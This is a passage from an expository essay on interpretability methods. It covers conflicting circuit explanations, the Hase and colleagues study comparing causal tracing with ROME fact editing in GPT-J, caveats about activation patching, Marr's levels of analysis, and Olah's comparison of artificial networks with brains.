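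Real networks are unlikely to be as simple as the example. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues exhaustively searched toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even among circuits that were both faithful and minimal. Replacing activations with those from other inputs separates explanations better than deleting parts does, but two incompatible explanations can still both score highly. When this happens, Méloux and colleagues advise reporting every explanation that fits. This is sensible, but a large set of circuits may not satisfy a reader who wants to know why a network made a decision.

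### Where a fact is, and where to change it

Researchers often support a claim about where a model stores information by editing that part of the model and showing that its behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is good evidence, using facts a language model had learned.

*Causal tracing* adds random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then copies activations from the noise-free run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

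In this example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If copying the activations of some layers raised it to 0.4, those layers would have recovered $(0.4 - 0.001)/(0.923 - 0.001)$, or about 43% of the loss. Averaged over many facts, the recovery is largest in fairly early feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues had therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such layer to replace a fact with a falsehood, for instance that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm the tracing results.

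But the peak for an individual fact is often at a different layer. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and edited each fact at several layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing is a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

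These last figures partly reflect how well ROME works at nearly every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. The other editing methods are a fairer test. Across all methods and several kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average. Although much of the variation remained unexplained, tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit was meant to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, a task of no practical use that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

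Editing can change a fact at layers where tracing did not locate it, possibly because of the residual stream. Each layer adds to a running sum, so a large enough change in one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence for a localisation unless the same edit fails elsewhere. The same applies to steering and lesions, which is why comparisons with random units matter so much.

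Later work has made it less certain how to interpret tracing results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Zhang and Nanda (2024), who found that the results of activation patching depend on details of the experiment's design, and McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found that when they removed one part of a language model, other parts compensated for it. Makelov and colleagues (2023) found that patching a direction in the activations can change the output by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts on two models, both small by today's standards, so tracing could still be a better guide to editing for other kinds of knowledge.

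### Marr's three levels

Several of these disputes arise because researchers use a method suited to one question to answer another. He et al. try to prevent this by sorting the methods according to three levels of analysis that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed for the brain. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves, the *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level describes how its parts carry out those steps. The table applies the levels to addition.

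| Level | In the 6502 | In a language model | Methods that suit the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Add two binary numbers | Give the right answer to "226 + 68 =" | Tests of behaviour, rules fitted to decisions |
| Algorithm | Add bit by bit and carry | Combine heuristics, or add angles on a helix | Probes, similarity analysis, sparse autoencoders |
| Implementation | Logic gates made of transistors | A few attention heads and about 200 units in each later feed-forward layer | Selectivity of units, lesions, patching |

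On this view, Jonas and Kording's lesions failed because the question was about the middle level and the results were about the lowest. Researchers who find that a game needs a certain transistor learn nothing about carrying bits unless they already suspect that there is an adder. He et al. argue that an explanation has to connect the levels, using different tools at each. Nikankin's study of arithmetic comes close to doing this, since it located the units, described what each responds to and showed how their contributions could add up to an answer.

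The levels are less helpful for disagreements within a single level. Causal tracing and editing both concern the implementation, so sorting them by level would not have shown that they address different questions. The levels also don't show whether an explanation is the only one that fits. In the example with units A and B, all three explanations describe the same computation, outputting $X$, and only lesions can distinguish them.

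### What neuroscientists would envy

Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks should be easier to understand than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise, and return to the same units for more data. They know every connection and its strength. They can construct inputs that excite a unit, and alter any unit or weight. They can also all study the same network, so any group can examine a unit that another group has described, whereas a neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting cell.

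Convolutional networks have the further advantage that they repeat the same weights across the image, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. Olah estimates that the early layers of GoogLeNet contain about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million cells in the first visual area of the human cortex. One person could look at all 1,000. Language models also reuse their weights, at every position in the text, but a large one still has more than a million units in its feed-forward layers.

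Some of these advantages have turned out to be smaller than Olah hoped. In the note, Olah treats constructed images as a way to separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the response. In the experiment with covered photographs published later that year, such images helped people no more than ordinary photographs did. Jonas and Kording had a complete recording and the full wiring of a chip that never changed, and they could lesion it without limit, but they still fell short of understanding it. Better access provides more data, but a shortage of data was not what held them back.

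Two things that researchers can do only with artificial networks seem more valuable. They can build the untrained copies that the dead-salmon test requires, whereas nobody can make a brain with normal anatomy and random connections. They can also replace part of a network with a version written by hand. Olah describes how Cammarata and colleagues reimplemented a large part of a vision network from scratch and spliced it into a model. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for the brain, that scientists understand a region when they can replace it with a synthetic one. A merely plausible explanation will often fail this test, because the replacement has to work. However, the researcher must also check that the network needs the part. In the example with two pathways, someone could replace unit A with a unit that does nothing and still get the right output.
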